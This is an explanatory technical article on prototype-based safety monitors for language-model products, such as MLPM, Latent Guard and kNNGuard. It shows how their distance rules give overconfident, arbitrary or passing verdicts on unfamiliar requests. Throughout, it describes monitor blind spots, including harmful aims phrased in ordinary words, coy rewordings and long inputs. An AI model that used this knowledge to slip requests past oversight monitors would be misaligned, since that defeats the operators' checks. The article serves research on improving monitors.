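# What prototype-based AI monitors do with requests unlike anything in their policy set

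## What is a prototype-based monitor, and when is a request unlike everything it stores?

Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models often add a monitor. This second program reads users' requests or the AI system's actions and flags those that break a policy, such as a ban on helping with fraud. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. The operator of a prototype-based monitor instead collects examples of allowed and forbidden requests, converts each one into a list of numbers, and stores the lists or their averages. The monitor then gives a new request the label of the stored list or average it most resembles.

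The method takes little compute and works well on requests similar to those the operator collected. But people keep asking AI systems for new things, and for old things in new words, and some of those requests resemble nothing in the collection. The monitor may then give a confident verdict anyway, give no verdict, or change over time as its operator adds the unfamiliar requests to the collection. Which of these happens depends on how the monitor compares requests.

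### From text to verdict

When a user asks, "How do I get back into my old email account?", the monitor first turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get nearby lists. A small separate network called a sentence encoder can produce the embedding. One widely used encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs 384 numbers per text. The monitor can also take its numbers from inside a language model, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Monitors that do this usually use the hidden state of the last token, because it is the only one computed from the whole request.

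The monitor then compares the embedding with its policy set, which is all the stored material, allowed and forbidden. In the simplest design each class has one prototype, the average of its examples:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_i$$

In this formula $h_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th stored example of class $c$, and $N_c$ is the number of examples in that class. The nearest-prototype rule gives a request with embedding $h$ the label of the closest prototype:

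$$\hat{c}(h) = \arg\min_{c}\; d(h, \mu_c)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance.

In a simple example of the rule, each embedding has two numbers. The allowed examples are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), so their mean is (2, 2). The forbidden examples, all about breaking into other people's accounts, are at (7, 1), (8, 3) and (9, 2), so their mean is (8, 2). The email question is at (4, 3). Its straight-line distance is 2.24 to the allowed mean and 4.12 to the forbidden mean, so the rule allows it.

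In practice, operators want to adjust how readily the monitor flags requests, so it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. One natural score is the distance to the allowed prototype minus the distance to the forbidden prototype, here 2.24 − 4.12, or −1.89 when calculated from the unrounded distances. With the threshold at zero, the monitor flags requests closer to the forbidden prototype, as the nearest-prototype rule would. An operator more worried about missing forbidden requests could lower the threshold to −2, and the monitor would then flag the email question too.

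The straight-line measure in this example is Euclidean distance,

$$d_E(h,\mu) = \sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-\mu_k)^2}.$$

Cosine distance looks only at the angle between two embeddings as seen from the origin:

$$d_{\cos}(h,\mu) = 1 - \frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

It ignores length, so the points (5, 2) and (50, 20) have the same cosine distance to everything. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how the stored examples spread out:

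$$d_M(h,\mu) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the stored examples vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. A deviation counts as larger in a direction where the examples vary less. For example, if the examples have a standard deviation of 2 along the first number and 0.5 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, then a deviation of 2 counts as 1 along the first number and as 4 along the second.

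Classifying by distance to a class average is a much older idea than language models. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) gave it an influential modern form, for recognising images from a handful of examples. With five examples of each of twenty handwritten characters, the method picked the right character 98.9% of the time. Every new image in those tests belonged to one of the twenty characters, so the method never had to answer "none of these". A safety monitor can receive a request that fits none of its classes whenever somebody invents a new kind of misuse.

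Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested whether unsafe language model responses can be detected by comparing responses only with safe examples. Similarity to the average safe response separated safe from unsafe responses about as well as guessing, while the difference between the safe and unsafe averages did clearly better on the same embeddings. The three monitors described below all store both classes.

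### Measuring a monitor

Imagine ten requests, four harmful and six harmless, to which a monitor gives these scores (higher means more suspect):

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Harmless | 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four harmful requests, so its recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) is 75%. It also flags two of the six harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 33%. Three of the five flagged requests are harmful, a precision of 60%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.67 here. Papers often multiply F1 by 100.

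AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in 20 of the table's 24 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

If each harmless request in the table appeared ten times, recall, false-positive rate and AUROC would stay the same, but precision would drop to 13% and F1 to 0.22. An F1 score from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on a chatbot whose users are nearly all harmless. AUROC can also mislead, because a monitor may rank requests well but still miss most of the harmful ones at the threshold in use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) guards against this by setting every monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless chat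 prompts, then reporting recall at that threshold.

### MLPM, Latent Guard and kNNGuard

The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, or MLPM, is the fullest recent version of the idea. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. It reads the hidden states of the language model that it protects. For each layer it stores the mean of the safe prompts and the mean of the harmful prompts, along with one covariance matrix that both classes share. When a request arrives, MLPM computes its Mahalanobis distance to the two means at a layer and turns the distances into a probability of harm. Snell and colleagues' paper contains the standard way to do that:

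$$P(\text{harm}\mid h) = \frac{e^{-d(h,\,\mu_{\text{harm}})}}{e^{-d(h,\,\mu_{\text{harm}})} + e^{-d(h,\,\mu_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The MLPM paper prints its version without the minus signs, which is evidently a slip, since the farther class would then get the higher probability. MLPM takes a weighted sum of the probabilities from the different layers, and a final function maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from the training prompts, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero so that only the informative layers count. These were mostly middle layers in the model Mistral and the last layers in OLMo2.

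Chrabąszcz and colleagues built the prototypes from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and compared MLPM with five guard models on eight sets of prompts. On OLMo2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, MLPM reached an average F1 of 90.18, compared with 88.93 for WildGuard, the best guard model, and 73.10 for ShieldGemma, the weakest. MLPM's narrow lead over WildGuard depends on the underlying model. It scored below WildGuard on comparable versions of Llama (88.30), Mistral (87.55) and Qwen3 (85.95). Two of the eight test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 on them. In a separate test on seven collections of ordinary prompts, such as school mathematics and coding tasks, MLPM on OLMo2 wrongly flagged about 0.8% of prompts.

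Much of the performance comes from the choice of distance. F1 on OLMo2 was 85.74 with Euclidean distance and all layers available, and the Mahalanobis correction raised it by more than four points.

Latent Guard is simpler. It grew out of a study of what language models represent internally, in which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two places in the input. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the very end of the input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, the clusters tracked refusal instead. Latent Guard uses the earlier position, where a harmful request that the model is about to answer still tends to sit among the harmful ones. As Karne reimplemented it, the score is

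$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{safe}}),$$

where each mean comes from 100 prompts and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, or one minus the cosine distance. The monitor averages this score over a band of layers.

Zhao and colleagues found Latent Guard competitive with the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B, and better in some cases. In a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the group also reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless instructions may vary between risk categories. A monitor that uses a single harmful average may therefore be unreliable on categories left out of that average.

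kNNGuard does away with averages. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, store individual prompts in a bank and look up the nearest ones, so each stored example is in effect its own prototype. The standard bank holds 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the procedure in detail. At each of nine layers of a language model, kNNGuard finds the 13 stored prompts with the smallest cosine distance to the request. These neighbours vote, each with a weight of one divided by its distance. If ten forbidden neighbours sit at distance 0.5 and three allowed ones at distance 0.25, the forbidden side has 10 × 2 = 20 votes and the allowed side 3 × 4 = 12, for a risk score of 20/32, or 0.63. Layers that separate the two halves of the bank more cleanly count for more in the total.

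A second branch runs the same vote on embeddings from a sentence encoder. If one branch's score is clearly farther from 0.5 than the other's, kNNGuard uses that score alone. Otherwise it blends the two. kNNGuard therefore treats distance from 0.5 as confidence, but that distance reflects only how lopsided the vote was. If all thirteen neighbours are forbidden, the score is 1 no matter how far they are from the request.

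### Why operators use them

The most obvious reason is that MLPM needs little extra computation or memory. It uses hidden states that the protected model already computes, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 0.001% of what the model uses to process the prompt. They estimate that the stored numbers would take up 768 kilobytes even if MLPM used all 32 layers of a model, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model.

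These monitors also need few examples. MLPM on OLMo2 had an average F1 of 85.65 with 100 training prompts. With 1,000, it reached 87.07, above four of the five guard models but below WildGuard. Its scores were lower on Mistral, at 79.57 with 100 prompts and 85.05 with 1,000. In hate-speech research, *HatePrototypes* (2026) similarly describes usable class prototypes from as few as 50 examples per class.

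For new kinds of misuse, the main advantage is that an operator can change the policy without retraining anything. To cover a new rule in kNNGuard, the operator edits the bank, and could add examples of a new scam within hours of learning about it. *kNNGuard* (2026), by Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports that building the 100-prompt bank took 7.95 seconds. A bank of 13,854 prompts took about seven minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took about seven hours. Mindgard reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six areas, from coding to attempts at hijacking the model. Results were best on telling on-topic from off-topic requests and weaker on safety and security.

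However, somebody has to learn of it first. Until then, the monitor can only compare requests with its hundred prompts, which cannot be close to everything people might ask.

### Kinds of unfamiliar request

A request is unfamiliar when its embedding is far from every stored example. This can happen for several quite different reasons. Suppose a monitor's forbidden examples cover fraud, account break-ins and malware, and its allowed examples cover cooking, homework and travel.

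A request can have a new aim but use ordinary words. Suppose a user asks, "Write forty cheerful reviews of my café, each from a different customer," and the operator has stored nothing about fake reviews. The monitor can detect that the request is new only if its embedding places the request far from the policy set. This request may not be far from it, because it uses the vocabulary of food and travel, and the monitor would then treat it as another café question.

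In the reverse case, a request expresses a known aim in new words. For example, "How might one gull open another gull's letterbox without learning its song?" could be a coy way to ask about breaking into someone's email, which the policy set covers. A reader might guess the meaning from context, but the request's embedding may or may not be close to the stored break-in requests, depending on how well it captures meaning beyond the wording.

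Many unusual requests are harmless. "Put this medieval recipe for eel pie into Morse code" is unlikely to resemble anything in the policy set, and no policy forbids it. Any rule that treats unusual requests as suspicious will also apply to harmless ones like this.

Finally, the input may be of a new kind. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, leave logs of their tool calls, such as "open calendar, read contacts, export file, send email." Every such log may differ from everything stored in a monitor built on chat messages, whatever the agent is doing.

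Ronchetti measured a mild version of this last problem, in which the inputs were new only in length. He stocked kNNGuard with prompts of at most 256 tokens and then tested it on inputs of more than 1,000. For the branch that reads hidden states, AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 to 0.554, close to guessing, averaged over two language models. On a second task, checking answers against source documents, the average cosine distance from an input to its nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on one of the models. The sentence-encoder branch held up on the long harmful-content prompts, with AUROC of 0.811 and 0.758 in the two set-ups. The encoder cuts every text off at 256 tokens, so it still compared texts of similar length, and the harmful topic in these prompts was already present near the beginning. Whether a request is unfamiliar therefore depends on the embedding as well as the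 policy set.

A request far from every prototype is different from one that lies between two classes. In the earlier example, with the allowed mean at (2, 2) and the forbidden mean at (8, 2), a request at (5, 2) is 3 units from each mean, while a request at (5, 42) is 40.1 units from each. The difference between the two distances is zero for both requests, so a monitor that keeps only this difference cannot tell them apart. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classifier cannot recover the right label, for instance because the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples.

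The remedies also differ. More examples of a new scam will help with the next request for it, but they may do nothing for a request on which people disagree. Some of MLPM's mistakes seem to involve such disagreement. On WildGuardMix, the source of its training prompts, it misclassified 23.68% of the test prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination and none of those about violence and physical harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that the categories with high error rates often involve subtle harms, which human annotators also find hard to label.

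A request at (5, 43), a little farther out, would meet one of three responses. The nearest-prototype rule always returns a label, however distant the closest prototype, and the result is confident assignment whenever the score comes out lopsided. A monitor with an extra rule can practise abstention, which means that it assigns no stored label and leaves the decision to another rule or a human reviewer. Hendrickx and colleagues write such a classifier as

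$$m(h) = \begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if the monitor rejects the input}\\ \hat{c}(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for "no label".

The last possibility, prototype drift, takes longer. If a reviewer decides that the request at (5, 42) was harmless and adds it to the three allowed examples, their mean moves from (2, 2) to (2.75, 12), and the monitor compares every later request with the new mean. With a thousand allowed examples around the same original mean, one addition would shift it by only 0.04, but a thousand similar additions would move it halfway to the added requests.

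## What verdict does a nearest-prototype rule give far from every prototype?

A nearest-prototype rule gives a verdict on every request, however far it is from the prototypes. The formula that turns distances into a score affects how confident that verdict looks, and some formulas change the verdict itself. An example with two-number embeddings shows how much the choice of formula matters.

Put the safe prototype at (0, 0) and the harmful one, an average of requests about breaking into accounts, at (2, 0). Suppose the first number rises with talk of passwords and locks, and the second with odd formatting. Three harmless requests arrive. "How do I get back into my old email account?" lands at (1.2, 0), between the prototypes and slightly nearer the harmful one. The eel-pie recipe in Morse code lands at (1.2, 50). A locksmith's catalogue, pasted in with a request to alphabetise it, lands at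 (10, 0). Five scoring rules give these results:

| Scoring rule | Email question (1.2, 0) | Morse recipe (1.2, 50) | Lock catalogue (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, shared covariance | 0.69 | 0.69 | almost 1 |
| Unsquared distances | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Squared distances, separate covariances | 0.43 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Difference of cosine similarities | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
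| Three nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |

Every row except the cosine one uses a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). A cosine difference can be negative, and the operator must pick a threshold to turn it into a verdict.

### Squared distances with a shared covariance

The formula shown earlier for turning distances into a probability of harm is called a softmax. It works for any set of class scores, which here are the distances with a minus sign. With two classes it simplifies to

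$$P(\text{harm}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell(h)}}, \qquad \ell(h) = D(h,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - D(h,\mu_{\text{harm}}),$$

where $D$ is whatever distance the monitor uses. The quantity $\ell$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 mean 0.88, and log-odds of 5 mean 0.993.

Now let $D$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for both classes. Multiplying out each squared distance gives

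$$D(h,\mu_c) = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

The first term, $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, is the same for both classes, so it cancels when the monitor subtracts one distance from the other:

$$\ell(h) = 2(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \left(\mu_{\text{harm}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

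The cancelled term was the only one that grew with the square of the distance, and so the only one that could have marked a request as far from everything. What remains is linear in the embedding. In the example, where $\Sigma$ leaves distances unchanged,

$$\ell(x,y) = x^2+y^2-\left[(x-2)^2+y^2\right] = 4x-4 .$$

The second number does not affect the log-odds. The email question and the Morse recipe both have log-odds of 0.8 and a probability of harm of 0.69, although one sits between the prototypes and the other is fifty units away from both. The catalogue, eight units beyond the harmful prototype, has log-odds of 36, which leaves a probability of safety of about 2 in 10 quadrillion. A request that matches the harmful prototype exactly has log-odds of only 4, or a probability of harm of 0.98, so the rule gives the catalogue a higher probability of harm than an exact match.

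This rule is closely related to linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for both, and estimates which cloud a point came from. (The standard version halves the squared distances, which would halve every log-odds figure here.) The catalogue request would be extremely unlikely to come from either cloud, but far less likely to come from the safe one. The odds therefore overwhelmingly favor the harmful cloud, but only because the method assumes the request came from one of the two.

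The same thing happens in almost every direction. At a distance $R$ from the safe prototype, along a line at an angle $\theta$ to the line joining the prototypes, the log-odds are $4R\cos\theta - 4$. As $R$ grows, they go to plus or minus infinity and confidence approaches 1, unless $\theta$ is exactly 90 degrees. Confidence grows more slowly in real embeddings, which have far more than two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, and the cosine is typically about 1/64 in size. At $R = 100$, $4R\cos\theta$ would still typically be about 6, positive or negative, so the monitor would be very confident in a verdict that depended on chance.

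### Unsquared distances

If the monitor leaves the distances unsquared, confidence levels off. The triangle inequality, which holds that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, gives

$$\left|\,d(h,\mu_{\text{safe}})-d(h,\mu_{\text{harm}})\,\right| \;\le\; d(\mu_{\text{safe}},\mu_{\text{harm}}).$$

The log-odds cannot exceed the gap between the prototypes. In the example the gap is 2, so the probability of harm lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The catalogue, with distances of 10 and 8, reaches the maximum. So do the harmful prototype, with distances of 2 and 0, and every point beyond it on the same line.

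For the Morse recipe, the distances are 50.014 and 50.006, and the difference of 0.008 gives a probability of 0.50. Because $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$, using distances instead of squared distances divides the log-odds by the sum of the two distances. A request far from both prototypes therefore needs a much bigger difference in squared distance to get the same confidence than a request close to them.

This behaviour seems better, but it has two drawbacks. A probability near 0.5 can mean either that a request is halfway between the prototypes or that it is far from both. The ceiling also rises with the distance between the prototypes. If they were 6 apart instead of 2, the ceiling would be 0.998, and a distant request on the line through them would again get a nearly certain verdict.

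Squaring changes only the confidence. Both versions pick the same closest prototype, so with a threshold of 0.5 they flag the same requests. With a threshold of 0.9, the squared version would flag the catalogue and the unsquared version would never flag anything in this example.

### A separate covariance for each class

Suppose instead that the safe examples spread out more than the harmful ones, with a variance of 4 in each direction compared with 1. This would be natural if the safe examples ranged over cooking, homework and travel while the harmful ones were all about one kind of crime. If each class has its own covariance, the terms that grow with the square of the distance no longer cancel:

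$$\ell(x,y) = \frac{x^2+y^2}{4} - \left[(x-2)^2+y^2\right].$$

Far from both prototypes, the second part is about four times the first, so the log-odds are large and negative. The catalogue's log-odds are 25 − 64 = −39, so the rule calls it safe with near certainty. The Morse recipe's are about −1,875. The rule calls a request harmful only inside a circle of radius 1.33 around the point (2.67, 0), and safe everywhere else. A request at (5, 0) is closer to the harmful prototype (three units) than to the safe one (five units), but the rule gives it only a 0.06 probability of harm.

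A full statistical treatment also penalizes the broad class by a fixed amount for its greater spread. This widens the circle to a radius of 2.34, but every distant point still goes to the broader class. If the harmful examples were the more varied ones, the monitor would flag every distant request. If each class were broader in a different direction, the verdict would depend on the request's direction.

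Chrabąszcz and colleagues first define the distance in MLPM with a separate covariance for each class, then switch to a shared covariance to save memory. This switch also changes how MLPM treats unfamiliar requests.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so its results depend on where the origin is. Kadadekar stresses that an average of safe responses is a location relative to the encoder's origin and does not by itself show which direction leads to harm. In the example, the safe prototype is at the origin, so it has no direction. Appending a third coordinate of 1 to every embedding fixes this. The distances stay the same, but the prototypes are now at (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1), and both have a direction.

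The Morse recipe, at (1.2, 50, 1), points almost at right angles to both prototypes, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to the harmful one and 0.02 to the safe one, a difference of 0.01. The email question has similarities of 0.97 and 0.64, a difference of 0.33. The catalogue's difference is 0.83, larger than the harmful prototype's own 0.55, because the catalogue points farther away from the safe prototype than the harmful prototype does.

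A request unlike both prototypes therefore scores near zero, so whether the monitor flags it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the monitor flags the Morse recipe. With a threshold of 0.1, it passes the recipe and everything else at right angles to both prototypes. Operators rarely choose the threshold with such requests in mind. Karne, for instance, set it for Latent Guard and other monitors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. If that procedure produces a threshold well above zero, a cosine monitor passes unfamiliar requests as a group. If nearly all the harmless prompts are close to the safe average, the threshold may be below zero, and the monitor flags the whole group.

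The two prototypes may also point in nearly the same direction because, as Kadadekar observes, safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt share a topic. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the prototypes, the difference score is at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$ in absolute value. For $c = 0.95$ the limit is 0.32, so familiar and unfamiliar requests all score in a narrow band around zero. The difference of cosines still separated safe from unsafe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of response pairs with human safety labels, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the encoder. But when scores are this close together, a small shift in the threshold can change the verdict on requests that score near zero.

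### Nearest neighbours

Suppose a monitor stores individual examples, with safe ones at (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and harmful ones in the same pattern around (2, 0). The three examples nearest to a request vote, each weighted by one divided by its distance from the request, as in kNNGuard.

The three examples nearest to the catalogue are all harmful, at distances of 7.5, 8.0 and 8.0, so the score is 1, the same as for a request in the middle of the harmful examples. Dividing each vote by distance doesn't change this, because the score is a ratio of votes and all the votes shrink together.

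The Morse recipe's score depends on small differences in where the collected examples happen to lie. The request's nearest neighbour is a harmful example at a distance of 49.507, followed by a safe one at 49.515 and another harmful one at 50.001. Their weights are nearly equal, so two harmful examples and one safe one give a score of 0.67. If only the nearest example counted, the score would be 1, and moving one safe example from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.6) would change it to 0, although the request is about fifty units from either position.

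kNNGuard measures cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2 and is about 1 for texts at right angles to each other. For a request at right angles to the whole bank, all thirteen votes would therefore have a weight of about 1, and the score at each layer would just be the share of forbidden prompts among the thirteen. The information that none of them is close has gone. A guard described in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) keeps it, by averaging the distances to the nearest stored references and comparing the average itself with a cut-off.

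### Which rule does MLPM follow?

The probability formula printed in the MLPM paper uses the unsquared Mahalanobis distance and is missing its minus signs. With the signs restored, each layer's confidence should level off as a request gets farther from both prototypes, at a ceiling that depends on how far apart the two prototypes are at that layer.

However, the MLPM paper's memory and computation estimates fit squared distances instead. For each class they count a stored vector $W=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and a stored number $b=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. These are enough for the linear formula that remains after the cancellation, but an unsquared distance also requires $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which needs the full matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that matrix takes about 34 megabytes per layer at half precision, or roughly a gigabyte for 32 layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues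 estimate 768 kilobytes for all 32. Their estimate of the extra computation likewise allows for only one multiplication of two vectors per class and layer, which is too little for the unsquared version. They call the method Gaussian discriminant analysis, and the standard form of that also uses squared distances. The difference matters because the monitor's layers become less sure of most far-off requests under the paper's formula, but more sure if the distances are squared. The released code would show which version the experiments ran.

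In either case, the last step of MLPM limits confidence. It converts the weighted sum $s$ of the layers' probabilities to a final score of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Each probability is at most 1, so $s$ can't exceed the sum of the positive weights, and this limits how high the final score can be.

If three layers have weights 3, 2 and −1, their weighted sum lies between −1 and 5, so the final score lies between 0.27 and 0.993 however extreme the request. When all three layers give a probability of 1, the score is 0.98. When all three give 0, it is 0.50, because the printed formula has no constant term to lower it. If every layer gives 0.5, as would happen for most distant requests with unsquared distances, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. This high score reflects only the weights, not evidence of harm. The monitor flags such a request if its threshold is below 0.88.

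With squared distances, a distant request would instead push each layer to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and the score would settle at one of seven values, depending on which layers are near 1. All of these figures come from the formula and invented weights, not from tests of MLPM on unfamiliar requests.

### Earlier work on confidence far from the data

Image recognition researchers found the same problem in ordinary neural networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always become highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class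 scores are linear functions of the input.

The proof multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers. Past a certain point, the scaled input stays in one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate gains a growing lead, so its softmax probability approaches 1, unless classes tie for the highest rate. In the two-prototype example, the log-odds of $4x-4$ are also linear, but one region covers the whole space.

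*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) tested the obvious remedy of replacing linear scores with distances. A small network, trained on ten classes of points in a plane, scored each class by minus the unsquared distance to a learned centre. After the softmax, confidence was uniform across regions that extended without limit, separated by the boundaries between classes. This is the levelling-off that the unsquared rule produces. The learned centres also often lay outside the clusters they were supposed to represent. This can happen because the softmax gives a class higher confidence when its centre is closer than the others, even if that centre is far away.

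Their alternative gives each class its own yes-or-no question, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. The probability for class $c$ is

$$p_c(h) = \frac{2}{1+e^{\,d(h,\mu_c)}},$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the probability rise towards 2.) In the two-prototype example, the email question would get 0.46 for safe and 0.62 for harmful. The catalogue would get less than 0.001 for both, and so would the Morse recipe. The monitor could read that as "neither".

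On deliberately corrupted photographs, this version's confidence matched its accuracy better than the softmax's did, and the two were similarly accurate. It did poorly in the test most relevant to unfamiliar requests. Padhy and colleagues tried to use confidence to tell images of entirely new kinds from ordinary ones, but confidence was also low on ordinary images that the network had misclassified, and the two groups overlapped. The researchers also had trouble training this version from scratch on ImageNet, which has many classes.

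Another remedy, proposed by Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, is to add a class that stands for "none of these". Its score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the squares of the embedding's numbers, with all the weights positive. The ordinary class scores are linear in the embedding, so the added score eventually overtakes them if the embedding keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this class, no ordinary class can approach a probability of 1 far from the data. For ReLU networks, they prove the stronger result that almost every input, multiplied by a large enough number, ends up in the added class.

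In the two-prototype example with squared distances, we can set the safe score to 0 and the harmful score to $4x-4$, then add a "none of these" class with a score of $0.5(x^2+y^2)-5$. For the email question the new score is only −4.28, so the probability of harm stays at 0.69. For the catalogue the harmful score is 36 and the new score is 45, so the monitor assigns it to "none of these" with probability above 0.999. It assigns the Morse recipe to the same class. In effect, the extra class restores the quadratic term that the shared covariance cancelled.

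Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs is less reliable on its own. When Rashid and colleagues trained a network on invented data to be unsure about such examples, its confidence dropped just outside the familiar data but became high again farther out. Their own method also uses such examples, because the proof covers only extremely distant inputs, and realistic unfamiliar images tend to be closer.

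### Real embeddings do not go on forever

These proofs require inputs that can grow without limit, but real inputs are bounded. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it accepts a finite number of texts, and their embeddings all lie within some finite distance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes a similar point about the ReLU proof, that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the range of inputs is bounded. Rashid and colleagues add that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, also keeps the class scores bounded. Language models generally use layer normalisation or a similar operation.

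The limit is quite tight with some encoders. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, in its standard setting, scales every embedding to a length of 1, so no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. If the safe and harmful averages of such embeddings are equally long and 0.5 apart, the log-odds under squared Euclidean distances stay between −1 and 1. The probability of harm then stays between 0.27 and 0.73 for every possible text, so the rule could not reach the extreme confidence seen with the lock catalogue.

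Mahalanobis distance can bring back much of the high confidence. If the stored examples have a standard deviation of only 0.02 in some direction, a deviation of 1 in that direction counts as 50. A limit still exists, but it may be too high to keep confidence down. The derivations can't determine the size of the effect in a working monitor, so it has to be measured.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, measured it for images and found less runaway confidence than the proofs might suggest. They argue that a deep network acts as a filter, keeping the features that distinguish its training classes and discarding the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so its embedding is often shorter than a familiar one and falls in a region of low confidence. The picture of an input racing off to infinity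 comes from examples with two or three numbers, where magnifying a familiar input is the easiest way to make an unfamiliar one. (The lock catalogue at (10, 0) is an example of exactly this sort.)

Pearce and colleagues' main experiment separated two causes of failure. They trained a network on each of five image collections in turn and tested whether its confidence could distinguish that collection from the other four. The average AUROC was 0.884. It rose to 0.926 when they replaced confidence with an estimate of how densely the training embeddings fill each part of the space. They attribute this gain of about four points to fixing excess confidence in empty regions. They attribute the remaining shortfall of 7.4 points to feature overlap, where the network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same place, which no scoring rule can fix. For the hardest collection, which has 100 classes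 of small photographs, the shortfall from overlap was 17.5 points. In one case they describe, a network confused ankle boots with digits.

A request's aim can likewise be new to the policy set even when its embedding is not. Suppose the user who wants forty fake café reviews sends a request that lands at (0.2, 0.1), among ordinary questions about cafés. Squared distances give a probability of harm of 0.04, and unsquared distances give 0.17. The other three rules also favour safe. The yes-or-no version gives safe a probability of 0.89, and the "none of these" class scores too low to matter. All of these rules work only from the embedding, so they can't detect that the aim is new.

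Pearce and colleagues found one encouraging exception when they took a network already trained on a large general collection of images and adapted it to each task. The overlap almost vanished, and the density estimate scored close to a perfect 1. The language models and sentence encoders behind prototype-based monitors are also trained on large general collections, so they may share this advantage. But the unfamiliar images in those tests came from unrelated collections, such as photographs of pets for a network that sorts satellite images. A new scam in everyday business language differs much less from familiar requests, and Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

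An encoder can also err in the opposite direction and place a familiar input far from the prototypes. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reviews a test of ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with stored prototypes. Compressing the images or adding faint noise drastically lowered their similarity to the prototypes, even though the images looked unchanged to people.

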